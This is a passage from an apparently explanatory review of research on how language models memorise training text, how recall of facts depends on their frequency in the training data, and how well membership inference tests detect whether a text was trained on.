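Speicher, Khan and colleagues (2024) studied this ability in *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs* by repeatedly training Pythia, Phi and Llama 2 models on the same string of random letters, usually 1,024 letters long. Pythia 1B spent about the first eight exposures learning which letters the string used. Its accuracy stayed at the level of random guessing until it began to learn their order.

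Speicher and colleagues trained Pythia 1B on strings of letters drawn from the full alphabet, with only one string in each training step. The model needed 29 exposures to predict 99% of the letters in its first string, but only eight after it had learned 15 others. It forgot earlier strings as it learned new ones, though it forgot them more slowly with practice. Models learned the strings more slowly when they were mixed with ordinary text.

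Models learned strings that used all 26 letters in fewer exposures than strings that used only two, although each letter is much harder to guess when there are 26 options. This is probably because a few letters are enough to identify a position in the string. A 26-letter alphabet allows 17,576 three-letter sequences, but a two-letter alphabet allows only eight, so the same sequences recur throughout a string that uses only two letters. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Speicher and colleagues found that making short prefixes more informative did not by itself speed up learning.

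They conclude that models may be more likely to memorise cryptographic keys than strings that are easier to guess, but they compared only random strings. When Huang and colleagues compared real passages with shuffled versions, the models usually memorised the real ones better, except for the 2.8B model at batch 10,000. A random key may be easier to learn than a random string made from only two letters, but harder than a sentence.

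Two measures of complexity also suggest that complicated text needs more exposures. Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, measured how much a standard compression program could shrink each passage, and found that more compressible passages needed fewer repeats. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) measured how complex each passage is to the model itself. When exposures were sparse, models memorised simple passages more readily than complex ones, which they seldom memorised without repetition. A random string made from two letters is an exception, since it compresses well but has no phrases or grammar for a model to use.

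Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) show in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* that a model can learn from one exposure under the right conditions. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on 100,000 random 100-bit sequences. Some sequences appeared far more often than others. After 40,000 training steps, they replaced all the sequences with new ones. Accuracy fell to chance, then recovered much faster than it had first risen.

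The largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorised some of the new sequences after a single exposure. A sequence counted as memorised when the model correctly predicted at least 90% of its bits, each from the bits before it. For scale, 32 tokens of prose contain about 100 bits of information if the model's average loss is 2.2.

The speed-up came partly from the attention layers, which bring together information from earlier positions. They learned a general way to identify a sequence from its beginning, which the model could reuse for new sequences. The feedforward layers stored the sequences themselves. By the end of training, the model had forgotten the original set, but it recalled some of it again when Nguyen and colleagues restored the old feedforward layers.

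Nguyen and colleagues show that one exposure can be enough for a transformer to memorise a sequence, but ordinary pretraining may not create the same conditions. Their models were trained only to memorise sequences of one kind, at ten times the learning rate used in Huang's single-exposure test, whereas a language model spends most of its training on text it will never need to repeat.

### Text that seems forgotten and then returns

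Duan and colleagues make the strongest case for lasting memory of text seen once. They tested Pythia 1B and Amber-7B, another open-data model, on passages from early in training. They excluded any passage that shared 30 or more consecutive tokens with another training sequence in the period they studied. They also excluded text that compresses well, to avoid lists and repeated phrases.

They gave the models 32 tokens of a passage and measured the edit distance between the output and the passage's next 64 tokens. For Pythia, they repeated this every 3,000 batches from batch 10,000 to batch 43,000, well before its second pass over the data. Individual passages became easier to reproduce about as often as they became harder, and the average score showed no trend. Most passages were never memorised.

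Some passages had an edit distance above 50 at batch 10,000 but fell below 10 within the next 10,000 batches. Duan and colleagues call this latent memorisation. They argue that the model had already stored these passages and that later training happened to make them accessible.

To test this, they made 200 altered versions of the model by adding a small amount of random noise to all its weights, and kept the output closest to the original passage. This recovered many of the latent passages from the batch 10,000 checkpoint. It did not work for passages that the model had never memorised, or for passages that had not yet appeared in its training. Sampling 200 outputs from the unaltered model at each of four levels of randomness did not reliably recover the latent passages.

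The two printed examples suggest another explanation, because both are the sort of text that exists in many slightly different versions. One is a Spanish message from a bot in an Ubuntu help channel, telling users that most channels are in English. The other is a standard disclaimer from a product-review blog. At batch 15,000, Pythia's version of the bot message included an instruction to type a command that is not in the target passage, so the model had probably learned it from another version. A filter that looks for 30 matching tokens in a row will miss versions that differ every 20 tokens.

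If near-copies like these remained in the data, the model could have been trained on several between batch 10,000 and the point where it reproduced the passage. The improvement would then come from more training on almost the same text.

The noise test does not rule this out, because Duan and colleagues chose the latent passages because the model later succeeded in completing them, but did not choose the comparison passages this way. Noise should more easily bring out any text that the model is close to completing, whatever the reason. A stricter control would use passages that the model had not yet seen but that also went from a high edit distance to a low one. If noise recovered those too, the effect would not depend on having seen the passage.

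Even if latent memories are real, this method is of limited use to an attacker, because choosing the best of 200 outputs requires already knowing the passage. The practical concern is that a developer might test a model, find no sign of a sensitive passage and release it, and further training could then bring the passage back. Duan and colleagues found that latent passages had much lower loss than other passages, so a developer could check for low loss as well as exact reproduction.

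### Why some rare text might survive

To recall a passage it saw only a few times, a model must retain it through later training. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* offers an explanation of this retention, based on how other training text affects memorised passages in Pythia.

Each training step moves the model's weights in some direction. For any passage, there is also a direction that would reduce its loss fastest. The effect of the step on the passage is

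change in loss = −(sensitivity of the passage) × (size of the step) × (alignment)

Alignment is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. It is positive when the step makes the passage more probable and negative when the step makes the passage less probable. If the two directions are at right angles, alignment is zero and the step does not change the passage's probability.

The researchers studied four groups of 32 passages for each model. One group was recited and one recollected, as Prashanth and colleagues define those terms. The other two were controls that the model could not reproduce, one of passages with few copies and one of passages with many. The researchers excluded code and repeating text. At each checkpoint, they simulated a training step and calculated how much each passage's own presence helped and how much the other text in the batch helped or hurt.

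In Pythia 1B, recited passages had an alignment of 0.3 to 0.4 with their own updates for most of training, compared with about 0.25 for recollected passages and 0.18 for the controls. One exposure therefore moves the model more directly towards a memorised passage than towards an ordinary one.

From batch 256 onwards, training on other text worked against the model's memory of recited passages, and this effect grew during training. It had almost no average effect on recollected passages. Weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks the weights slightly at every step, also worked against recited text. The researchers conclude that the model constantly overwrites recited passages and needs repeated exposures to restore them, whereas recollected passages lie in directions that other updates barely change. Most of the overwriting happened in the lower layers, and it was weaker in larger models,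 which may help explain why they forget less.

This could explain how a rare passage stays memorised, but not why the model memorised it. The controls were also almost unaffected by other text, yet the model could not reproduce them. We would expect near-zero alignment for most text, because two random directions in a model with a billion parameters are almost always nearly perpendicular.

Overwriting may be why a model needs many repetitions to recite a text, but the repetition could also cause the overwriting. Training on thousands of copies of a licence may give its exact wording a higher probability than other documents support, and training on those documents would then lower the probability again.

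At batch 10,000, a simple classifier using both the measurements and loss correctly sorted 90.6% of the 128 passages into memorised and not memorised. Using loss alone, it sorted 84.4% correctly, about eight fewer passages.

The data has other weaknesses. Pythia's makers did not publish the optimiser's internal state, so the researchers had to estimate part of it and leave out momentum, which carries the effect of earlier steps forward. They also counted only exact copies when classifying passages, so a recollected passage may have had many near-copies. The averages are for 32 passages, so they could be quite different in another sample.

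### How much the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement is about definitions. Prashanth et al. compare recollection to a person remembering something after one experience, but their rule allows up to five exact copies and any number of near-copies. Huang et al. ask whether one exposure is enough. Most of the examples of recollection that Prashanth et al. print would fit Huang et al.'s template or variation categories, so both papers can be right about the same passage.

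The two groups also agree more than their different terms suggest. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training dynamics, shares three authors with the taxonomy paper: Stella Biderman, Mohammad Aflah Khan and Naomi Saphra. *Position* accepts that models need substantial repetition to memorise text word for word. Von Arx and Dieudonné reached the same conclusion with their 3-billion-parameter models.

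Model size could explain some of the remaining difference. Huang's single-exposure test stopped at 6.9B parameters, and recollection was still increasing at 12B. In Hubble, the larger models needed fewer copies, so a much larger model might need very few exposures. But larger models usually train on much more text, and that dilution would make rare text harder to recall. None of these experiments shows which effect would be stronger at hundreds of billions of parameters.

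A convincing case of learning from one exposure would be a passage with no near-copies that a model cannot complete just before training on it but can complete afterwards. None of these studies reports such a case in ordinary language pretraining. Duan and colleagues come closest, but their printed examples probably have near-copies. Huang's test makes it very unlikely that models of up to about 7 billion parameters can memorise most passages from one exposure, though it was too small to detect rare exceptions. Passwords and other random strings are even less likely to be memorised this way, since the models could repeat only about five tokens of shuffled text after seeing it once.

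## How is recall of facts linked to their frequency?

Language models answer questions about a fact more reliably when more of their training documents mention it. Experiments that add or remove documents show that this link is at least partly causal. Larger models recall more of the rare facts than smaller models. A model may still fail to produce a fact it has stored, and this happens more often with rare facts.

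Researchers estimate how often a fact appears in training data, such as Dante's birth in Florence, by counting the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. Counting copies of one exact sentence is not enough, because the fact can appear in thousands of differently worded sentences, and someone may ask about it in words that match none of them.

### Counting documents about a fact

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues made some of the first counts of this kind on full training corpora. They used entity linking, which matches each name in a text to an entry in a knowledge base, so that "Dante" and "Alighieri" count as the same person. Processing 2.1 terabytes of text, including the Pile, took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

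They then linked the questions and answers in two trivia collections, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", a document is relevant if it mentions both Dante and Florence. If a question named several entities, they used the one that appeared most often alongside the answer.

A document can mention both entities without stating the fact. The team checked one relevant document for each of 300 TriviaQA questions. Only 33% of these documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained some relevant information. A question with 90 relevant documents may therefore have only about 30 that give the answer.

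The number of documents that mention only the question entity, or only the answer, predicted accuracy less well. It correlated with accuracy overall, but not for questions whose two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents. The fame of Dante or Florence alone therefore does not explain a model's success on those questions.

### Accuracy and the number of documents

The team tested GPT-Neo and BLOOM, a family of multilingual models with public training data. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of TriviaQA questions that had about ten relevant documents and more than 55% of those that had about 10,000. Its accuracy rose by roughly 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase in relevant documents, similar to the logarithmic pattern that Carlini's team found for exact wording. GPT-Neo showed the same trend.

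Kandpal and colleagues checked whether questions about rare facts are simply harder. People who had answered Natural Questions with the source text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. GPT-Neo showed a similar pattern when given a Wikipedia paragraph containing the answer. Questions about rare facts are therefore no harder to understand, although the facts could still be harder to remember.

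The team also tested whether frequency has a causal effect on recall. They trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, then chose 100 TriviaQA questions at each level of frequency and deleted all documents relevant to those questions, about 30% of the corpus. They trained a second model on the rest. The second model was much less accurate on questions that originally had many relevant documents. The difference was small on questions that had few, because the first model had mostly got them wrong too.

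This is good evidence that models learn such facts from documents that mention both entities. But Kandpal and colleagues deleted all of a question's documents, so the experiment does not show how much each extra document adds. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps. The team tried to allow for this by looking only at questions whose documents they had deleted, but the shorter training could have lowered accuracy on those questions too.

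### Rare facts in larger models

On Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size. The researchers extended this line and estimated that a BLOOM model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match human accuracy, although their introduction gives 10¹⁵ as an example. The models they measured spanned about two and a half orders of magnitude, and 10¹⁸ is almost seven orders of magnitude beyond the largest.

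In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) were even less optimistic about scale, finding that most of its benefit came on popular subjects. They built PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions, and used each subject's monthly Wikipedia page views as a proxy for its frequency in training. On the 4,000 least popular questions, GPT-Neo models with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and OpenAI's much larger GPT-3 scored 19%.

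PopQA also showed that some facts are easy to guess. A person's name often suggests their country, and "red" is a reasonable answer to many questions about colour. Accuracy on questions about countries was high and hardly varied with popularity. A film's director was harder to guess, and accuracy on those questions rose clearly with popularity.

The models in both studies are now far out of date. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested 32 newer models on 1,094 questions about little-known facts for which sources give more than one answer. Qwen3.5 with 2 billion parameters failed to give any verified answer to 81.35% of the questions, while the 397-billion-parameter version failed on 8.50%. The larger model gave every verified answer for only 32.27% of the questions, compared with 1.65% for the smaller one.

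Scale can therefore greatly improve recall of obscure facts, and the effect is regular enough that *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses such facts to estimate the size of closed models. The Qwen result does not directly refute the BLOOM forecast, because the questions differ and nobody outside the company can count the relevant documents in Qwen's training data. A fact that was rare in BLOOM's corpus may also be more common in a newer, larger one.

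Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined model size and frequency in one formula. They asked each of 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, then scored how well the titles, authors and other details matched real publications. For 16 models with known sizes, they fitted

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

P is the number of parameters and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic. The constants α, β and γ are estimated from the data. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. Model size and topic frequency together explained 60% of the variation in quality, and 74% to 94% within a single model family.

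Near the middle of the curve, a tenfold increase in parameters raised the score by 0.22 to 0.24 in the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, while a tenfold increase in works on the topic raised it by only about 0.08. The second figure may understate the effect of seeing a fact more often, because a topic with more publications also has more separate references to remember. However, the models could choose which references to give, so their scores probably reflect the best-known works on each topic.

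Smith and colleagues suggest that a model must store more facts than it has separate internal directions for, so the facts interfere with one another. In their account, repetition would strengthen a fact's signal and extra parameters would reduce the interference. They acknowledge that their results fit this explanation but don't rule out others.

The effect of popularity also varies between recent models. *Beyond Questions* (2026) compared three groups of 200 entities, measuring popularity by the number of statements about each entity in Wikidata, a public knowledge base. Recall is the share of the relevant facts that a model produced.

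| Model | Recall, least popular | Recall, middle | Recall, most popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.340 | 0.340 | 0.472 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.354 | 0.368 | 0.472 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.092 | 0.092 | 0.086 |

Llama 4 Scout produced so few facts about any group of entities that popularity could make little difference. GPT-5.4 produced more facts about popular entities, but a smaller share of those facts were correct.

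### Stored facts that questions fail to bring out

A model may have learned a fact even if it answers a question about it incorrectly. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested storage and recall separately, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. To test storage, they gave the model the text leading up to the fact, typically about 100 words, and asked it to complete the statement or answer a question about the fact. They counted the fact as stored if more than half of the model's gradable answers were correct on either task.

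For a fact to count as known, the model had to pass a harder test. It had to answer four questions without the surrounding text, again getting each one right more than half the time. Two of the questions tested the fact in reverse. For example, a model might correctly answer that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, but fail to say which band played its first gig there.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25% to 33% of them unless they first generated intermediate reasoning. The gap in encoding between popular and rare facts was only a few percentage points, while the gap in recall often exceeded 25 points. By reasoning, the models recalled 40% to 65% of the facts that they had encoded but could not recall directly.

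Part of the difference between encoding and recall comes from how the two are defined. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tests, but as known only if it answers all four questions correctly. A model with an independent 93% chance of answering each question correctly would get all four right for only 75% of facts. The surrounding text may also help a model guess, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable facts. Still, the results make it hard to argue that these models fail on rare facts mainly because they never stored them.

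### Invented biographies in Hubble

The Hubble models allow a similar comparison with known exposures, since Wei and colleagues planted texts in their training data a random number of times. These included biographies of invented people, each giving a nationality, birthplace, university, birth date, email address, occupation and random identifier. The researchers asked the models for one detail at a time, supplying different amounts of the other information.

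One biography begins with Dora Sloan's nationality and birthplace. The full-context prompt includes those sentences, followed by "Dora is an alumni of". The name-only prompt is "Dora Sloan is an alumni of". In some tests the model generated the answer, while in others the researchers checked which of ten options (fifteen for email addresses) it gave the highest probability.

With full context, the 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens recovered details with close to 100% accuracy after 16 copies. Accuracy was much lower when the prompt gave only the name. The model had seen the facts equally often in both tests, so the difference comes from the prompt. A prompt that repeats the training text can work even if the model has learned a string of words rather than facts about Dora.

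Results also varied by type of detail:

- **Nationality:** Even the standard models, which had never trained on the biographies, could often infer it from the name.
- **Occupation:** Given only the name and nationality, the models chose the right occupation less than half the time, even after many copies. They chose most other details almost perfectly.
- **Email address:** The models recovered it well with every kind of prompt. The 8B model trained on 500 billion tokens picked the right address for 86% of heavily repeated biographies, although the wrong options looked very similar.
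- **Random identifier:** The models could generate it with full context but not from the name alone, when they continued with a generic statement instead.

A model can recall one detail from a document and fail to recall another that appeared in its training data exactly as often. Only comparison with the standard models shows that a correct answer about nationality may be a good guess.

Some facts are never stated in the text. The researchers added chat logs by people with assigned personalities to the training data, then gave the models a username and ten personality descriptions to choose from. The models did little better than chance. When the researchers instead asked which username matched a description, the 8B model was right 34% of the time for chats with 64 copies in the data, compared with 10% by chance.

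### Paraphrases and related texts

Exact copies always state a fact in the same words, unlike most real text, so Wei and colleagues trained two more models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on paraphrased biographies. A biography assigned 64 copies appeared in 64 different versions, and software checked that each version contained every detail.

When the researchers gave the 8B models the rest of the original biography and a choice of answers, the model trained on exact copies was 100% accurate and the one trained on paraphrases was 89% accurate. When they gave only the name, the model trained on paraphrases recovered more details than the one trained on exact copies at high numbers of copies.

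The likely reason is that a model trained on identical copies can rely on the preceding sentences, while paraphrases keep changing those sentences and leave the name as the most reliable cue. The benefit of paraphrases depended on model size and on the test. The 1B model trained on paraphrases could not generate the details from the name alone.

Texts that do not restate a fact may also help a model recall it. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) trained OLMo 2 7B further on material about a chosen set of facts. Adding surrounding knowledge, such as background a reader would need, improved recall about as much as adding the same amount of paraphrased text. Counting the documents that mention both entities in a fact would miss some of this material.

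### How much models learn from each exposure

Models may differ in how many exposures they need to learn the same fact. *From Data to Knowledge* (Christoph, Ploner and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models, covering four designs at two sizes each, with 172 million to 432 million parameters. All were trained on the same five billion tokens of Wikipedia. The study counted an occurrence of a fact whenever both of its entities appeared in one sentence, and tested recall by checking which answer made a statement most probable.

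They modelled the chance of a correct answer after *x* occurrences as

1 − L₀ − x₀ / (1 + x)^α

L₀ and x₀ are the same for all the models, with fitted values of 0 and 0.88. Each model has its own α, and a higher α means the model learns more from each occurrence.

| Design | Size | α | Accuracy, under 1,024 occurrences | Accuracy, 1,024 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 209M | 0.084 | 26.2% | 83.4% |
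| GPT-2 | 355M | 0.098 | 28.6% | 87.5% |
| Llama | 208M | 0.103 | 29.1% | 88.7% |
| Llama | 360M | 0.120 | 32.7% | 85.4% |
| xLSTM | 247M | 0.086 | 26.4% | 79.4% |
| xLSTM | 406M | 0.100 | 29.0% | 82.2% |
| Mamba2 | 172M | 0.087 | 26.8% | 82.2% |
| Mamba2 | 432M | 0.106 | 30.5% | 81.4% |

According to the formula, the larger Llama model needs about 375 occurrences to reach the accuracy that the smaller one reaches after 1,000. In every design, the larger model did better on the less frequent facts. On frequent facts, two of the larger models did better and two did worse.

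Christoph and colleagues conclude that models differ notably on rare facts but perform similarly on frequent ones. The table only partly supports this, because scores span 9.3 percentage points for frequent facts and 6.5 for less frequent ones. It shows more clearly that larger models did consistently better on the less frequent facts. Judging from the overall scores, only about 3% of the questions concerned frequent facts, so the differences between models on those facts may be due more to chance.

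The formula also fits frequent facts poorly. It implies that the larger Llama model would need about three million occurrences to reach 85% accuracy, yet the model averaged 85.4% on all facts that occurred at least 1,024 times. α is therefore safer for ranking models than for predicting whether a model will recall a particular fact. All the models were small, and the researchers do not know whether the pattern continues above a billion parameters.

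### When frequency starts to matter during training

Biderman and colleagues tested checkpoints of the deduplicated Pythia models on TriviaQA and simple arithmetic, and counted how often each relevant entity or number had occurred in the training data up to each checkpoint. In models with 2.8 billion parameters or more, accuracy began to rise with frequency after about 65,000 batches, or 45% of training. This link was largely absent from smaller models and earlier checkpoints.

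The second pass over the data began much later, around batch 99,000, so repeating the corpus cannot explain the change. A simpler explanation is that a model must answer some questions correctly before its accuracy can vary with frequency. The smaller models rarely answered correctly at any frequency. In multiplication, the accuracy gap between the most frequent 10% of numbers and the least frequent 10% widened as training continued.

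Frequency also affects whether a model sticks to a fact it learned when the prompt contradicts that fact. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) gave Pythia models a false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then asked for the capital of Poland. They tried almost 63,000 combinations of country and city, and counted how often each name appeared in the Pile.

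When a prompt gave a false capital for a country, the models were more likely to answer with the real one the more often the country appeared in the training data. They were also less likely to repeat the false capital if it was a frequently mentioned city such as Beijing, possibly because they strongly associate Beijing with China. As model size increased, up to 2.8 billion parameters, the models repeated the false capital less often, first for frequently mentioned countries and then for rarer ones.

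Yu and colleagues traced much of this behaviour in Pythia 1.4B to a single attention head, a small component that carries information between positions in the text. When they reversed and reduced its output, the model gave the false capital 88% of the time and the real one 4%. Even a strong memory of a frequent fact can therefore depend on a component that is easy to disrupt. The effect did not always carry over to other tasks.

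### Choosing the more familiar name

A model can also use frequency in place of knowledge. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, asked OLMo 2 models questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. France appears more often in OLMo 2's pretraining data (211.5 million mentions to Brazil's 67.3 million), but Brazil has the larger area. At each checkpoint, they measured how well three things predicted the model's choice: which name was more frequent, which came first in the prompt, and which was correct.

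The 18 tasks covered nine kinds of comparison, each in two directions, such as larger and smaller. At the first public checkpoint of OLMo 2 32B, after 9 billion tokens, the model was mostly picking the more frequent name. Frequency was the best predictor of its choices on 15 tasks, including eight of the nine that asked for the smaller value, where the more frequent name is usually wrong.

Next, position in the prompt usually became the best predictor of the model's answer, and then the correct answer did, if the model learned the task at all. When comparing countries by area, the 32B model started to rely on the correct values after about 400 billion training tokens and the 13B model after about a trillion, but the 1B and 7B models never did.

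In Pythia, the effect of frequency appears late in training, while in OLMo 2 it appears at the start and then fades. Biderman and colleagues measured whether Pythia models answered correctly more often when the relevant names were frequent, which requires some knowledge, whereas Chan and colleagues measured whether OLMo 2 chose the more frequent name, even if it was wrong.

Frequency can distort the results of any test that offers a choice of answers. Countries that are mentioned more often tend to be larger, so a model that always picks the more familiar name will correctly answer many questions about which of two countries is larger without knowing either area. Also asking which country is smaller reveals this, because the same model will get many of those questions wrong.

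To test whether frequency causes this behaviour, Chan and colleagues trained models with 163 million parameters on text in which countries appeared about equally often. These models had a much weaker early preference for frequent names and learned the correct comparisons sooner. But balancing the mentions meant choosing different passages, which also changed the topics. The team has no causal evidence for larger models.

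### What remains correlational

Most curves relating accuracy to frequency compare different facts, and frequent facts differ from rare ones in other ways too. For instance, well-known people have longer articles, and their lives involve other well-known people and places. A model could learn more about them from this related material, even if the number of documents stating a particular fact stayed the same.

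More accurate counts do not solve this problem. *NanoKnow* (2026) counted the documents verified as relevant to each question in the training data of nanochat, a small open-data model. Nanochat's accuracy was more than twice as high on questions with more than 50 such documents as on questions with one to five. Verification removes many irrelevant documents from the count, but the questions in the two groups still concern different facts.

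*LMEnt* (2025) tracked mentions of entities throughout training, including mentions that a search for the exact name would miss. Frequency alone did not determine which facts the models learned and forgot. When a fact first appeared and how the text referred to the entity may also have mattered.

The results for PopQA, scholarly references and recent commercial models rely on substitutes for frequency, such as page views or publication counts. Kandpal and colleagues ranked TriviaQA questions by the number of relevant documents in each of five corpora, and the rankings were very similar, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. This supports using one corpus to roughly estimate the ranking in another, but it doesn't show that page views can be used to estimate how often a fact appears in the training data.

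The Hubble biographies provide the clearest causal evidence on the number of exposures, because the researchers assigned the copies at random. But the biographies describe invented people in a fixed format, while real facts usually appear in varied texts alongside much related information. None of these studies gradually changed the number of documents about real facts and retrained a large model each time. BLOOM's gain of about 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase in documents therefore comes from comparing different questions, and adding documents about a particular fact might help more or less than that.

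## Can one tell whether a particular text was in the training data?

Membership inference means judging from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. A novelist might use it to find out whether a company trained a model on her book. Current tests usually do little better than guessing on text that appeared only once or a few times in the training data, but they can work well on text that appeared many times. If a model reproduces a long passage word for word, that is also strong evidence that it was trained on the passage.

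Researchers check these tests on open-data models because they can look up whether a text was in the training data. They can run the same tests on a closed-data model, but they cannot find out how often the results are wrong.

### Tests based on loss

A model tends to have a lower loss on text it trained on than on similar text it did not. The simplest test classes a text as a member (part of the training data) if its loss is below a threshold, and as a non-member otherwise. But loss depends far more on how predictable a text is than on whether the model trained on it, so a new weather report can easily have a lower loss than a poem from the training data.

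Other tests try to correct for predictability. In each one, a lower score points to membership.

| Test | Score |
|---|---|
| Loss | Average loss on the text |
| Reference | Loss on the text minus another model's loss on it |
| Zlib | Loss divided by the size of the text after compression |
| Neighbourhood | Loss minus the average loss on slightly altered versions |
| Min-K% | Average loss on only the least probable tokens |

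Most studies report AUC (0.5 is chance), which averages a test's performance over all possible thresholds. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) object in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* that such averages hide whether a test can confidently identify any member of the training data. They recommend reporting the share of members a test catches while wrongly flagging at most 0.1% of non-members. Most earlier tests did poorly by that measure.

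### Early results on Pythia

In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) ran these five tests on Pythia, taking members from the Pile's training set and non-members from its held-out test set. On a sample of the whole Pile, the loss test scored 0.513 for the deduplicated 12B model and the reference test scored 0.558. No test reached 0.6 on any other source except GitHub, where the best score for that model was 0.690.

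The results are poor partly because the models were trained on most text only about once. Across another family of models, scores rose steadily with the number of passes each model made over its training data.

Another reason is that many non-members overlap heavily with the training data. On average, 41% of the seven-word sequences in held-out biomedical papers and 77% of those in held-out code also occurred in the training set. When the team kept only biomedical non-members with at most 20% overlap, the loss test's score on the same model rose from 0.506 to 0.780.

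The tests also missed near-copies. Duan and colleagues replaced one random token in each member. At a threshold that flagged 10% of real non-members, the loss test flagged essentially none of these altered members. The out-of-place token probably raised the loss by more than any memory of the passage had lowered it.

### Members and non-members that differ in date or style

Some earlier studies reported AUCs above 0.7, often using text from before a model's cutoff date as members and later text as non-members. Duan's team tried this with Wikipedia by replacing their non-members with articles created from August 2023 onwards. The reference test's AUC for Pythia 12B rose from 0.579 to 0.796. Much of that score reflects the age of the articles rather than whether the model trained on them.

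A classifier can exploit such differences without using the model. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, trained one on the words in WikiMIA, a test set that compares Wikipedia articles from before 2017 with articles from after 2023. It identified 94.7% of the members while wrongly flagging 5% of the non-members, far better than the best published test that used a model. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, ran a similar check on six datasets that researchers assembled after a model's release, and found strong differences between members and non-members in all six.

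Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that better tests would not solve the problem. To accuse a developer, a claimant must show that the test would rarely flag the text if the model had not trained on it. Measuring that rate requires comparable texts known to be absent from the training data, and a claimant usually has none. The argument does not apply when the model reproduces the text. It also does not apply to random strings that an author planted in advance, because the author can compare them with other random strings that were never published.

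Pythia's published data order allows a cleaner comparison. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the deduplicated models at batch 97,000, shortly before the end of the first pass through the data. It treats text from earlier batches as members and text from later batches as non-members. Because the data had been shuffled, the two groups differ only by chance. The Pile's held-out set is less suitable for these models, because EleutherAI deduplicated only the training set.

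Classifiers that used only the text had AUCs between 0.490 and 0.505 on this comparison. Tests on models from 70M to 2.8B parameters had AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513, and none was significantly better than chance. The standard error was about 0.013, so the study could easily have missed a true AUC of 0.52.

*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared texts from OLMo 2's training data with texts outside it, matched on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and quality. The best of 15 tests that needed no labelled examples was zlib, with an average AUC of 0.68. It scored 0.59 on pretraining data and 0.78 on mid-training data, where curated maths problems were especially easy to detect. Scores rose with model size up to 13B and then levelled off. Deliberately mismatching the two groups of texts changed some scores by as much as 0.42.

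Even 0.68 may be slightly too high, because Shi and colleagues discarded any non-member text that shared 20% or more of its 13-token sequences with the training data. A stricter filter of this kind greatly inflated the scores in Duan's experiment. A classifier based on vocabulary alone scored 0.50 on the matched groups, but it might not detect a difference in how much the groups overlap with the training data.

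### Stronger tests with reference models

A tester can do better by training other models for comparison. Carlini and Chien's team developed the likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, which trains many reference models on random parts of a dataset, so that some include a given text and others do not. It then calculates

score = (likelihood of the target's loss if it trained on the text) / (likelihood of that loss if it did not)

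The reference models show what losses to expect in each case, which corrects for how predictable the text is.

*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of LiRA on web text, using over 4,000 models trained for the study. With 128 reference models and one pass over the data, LiRA's AUC stayed below 0.7 for every model size from 10 million to 1 billion parameters. It was 0.699 at 85 million and 0.553 at 1 billion, with no steady trend between them. The attack worked better when training data was repeated. On a 44-million-parameter model, its AUC was 0.620 after one pass over the full dataset and 0.744 after two passes over half of it.

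The LiRA test could detect training text that the model could not realistically reproduce. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as most likely to be members of the training data, 713 were. Even for the member that was easiest to extract, a user would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of seeing the exact continuation.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, came close to an ideal comparison by repeating the 50-billion-token mid-training stage of OLMo 2 1B with new documents inserted. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, then used a coin flip to decide which document in each pair to insert. The reference model came from the Allen Institute's own run, which used the same data in the same order but without the insertions.

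The table shows results for 4,832 pairs of documents, where the model trained once on one document and never on the other. The last column gives the number of matched pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting that the model trained on a collection.

| Available for comparison | AUC | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, using loss alone | 0.519 | n/a |
| Nothing, using the best test | 0.566 | n/a |
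| Checkpoint from before mid-training | 0.603 | 87 |
| Official run with the data in another order | 0.745 | 14 |
| Official run with the same order | 0.767 | 13 |

One exposure therefore has a measurable effect, raising the probability of each token by about 2% on average, but the ordinary tests barely detect it. The effect varied so much between documents that even with the best reference model, the test identified only 3.8% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. If 0.2% of the tested documents were members, more than 99% of those flagged would be false alarms.

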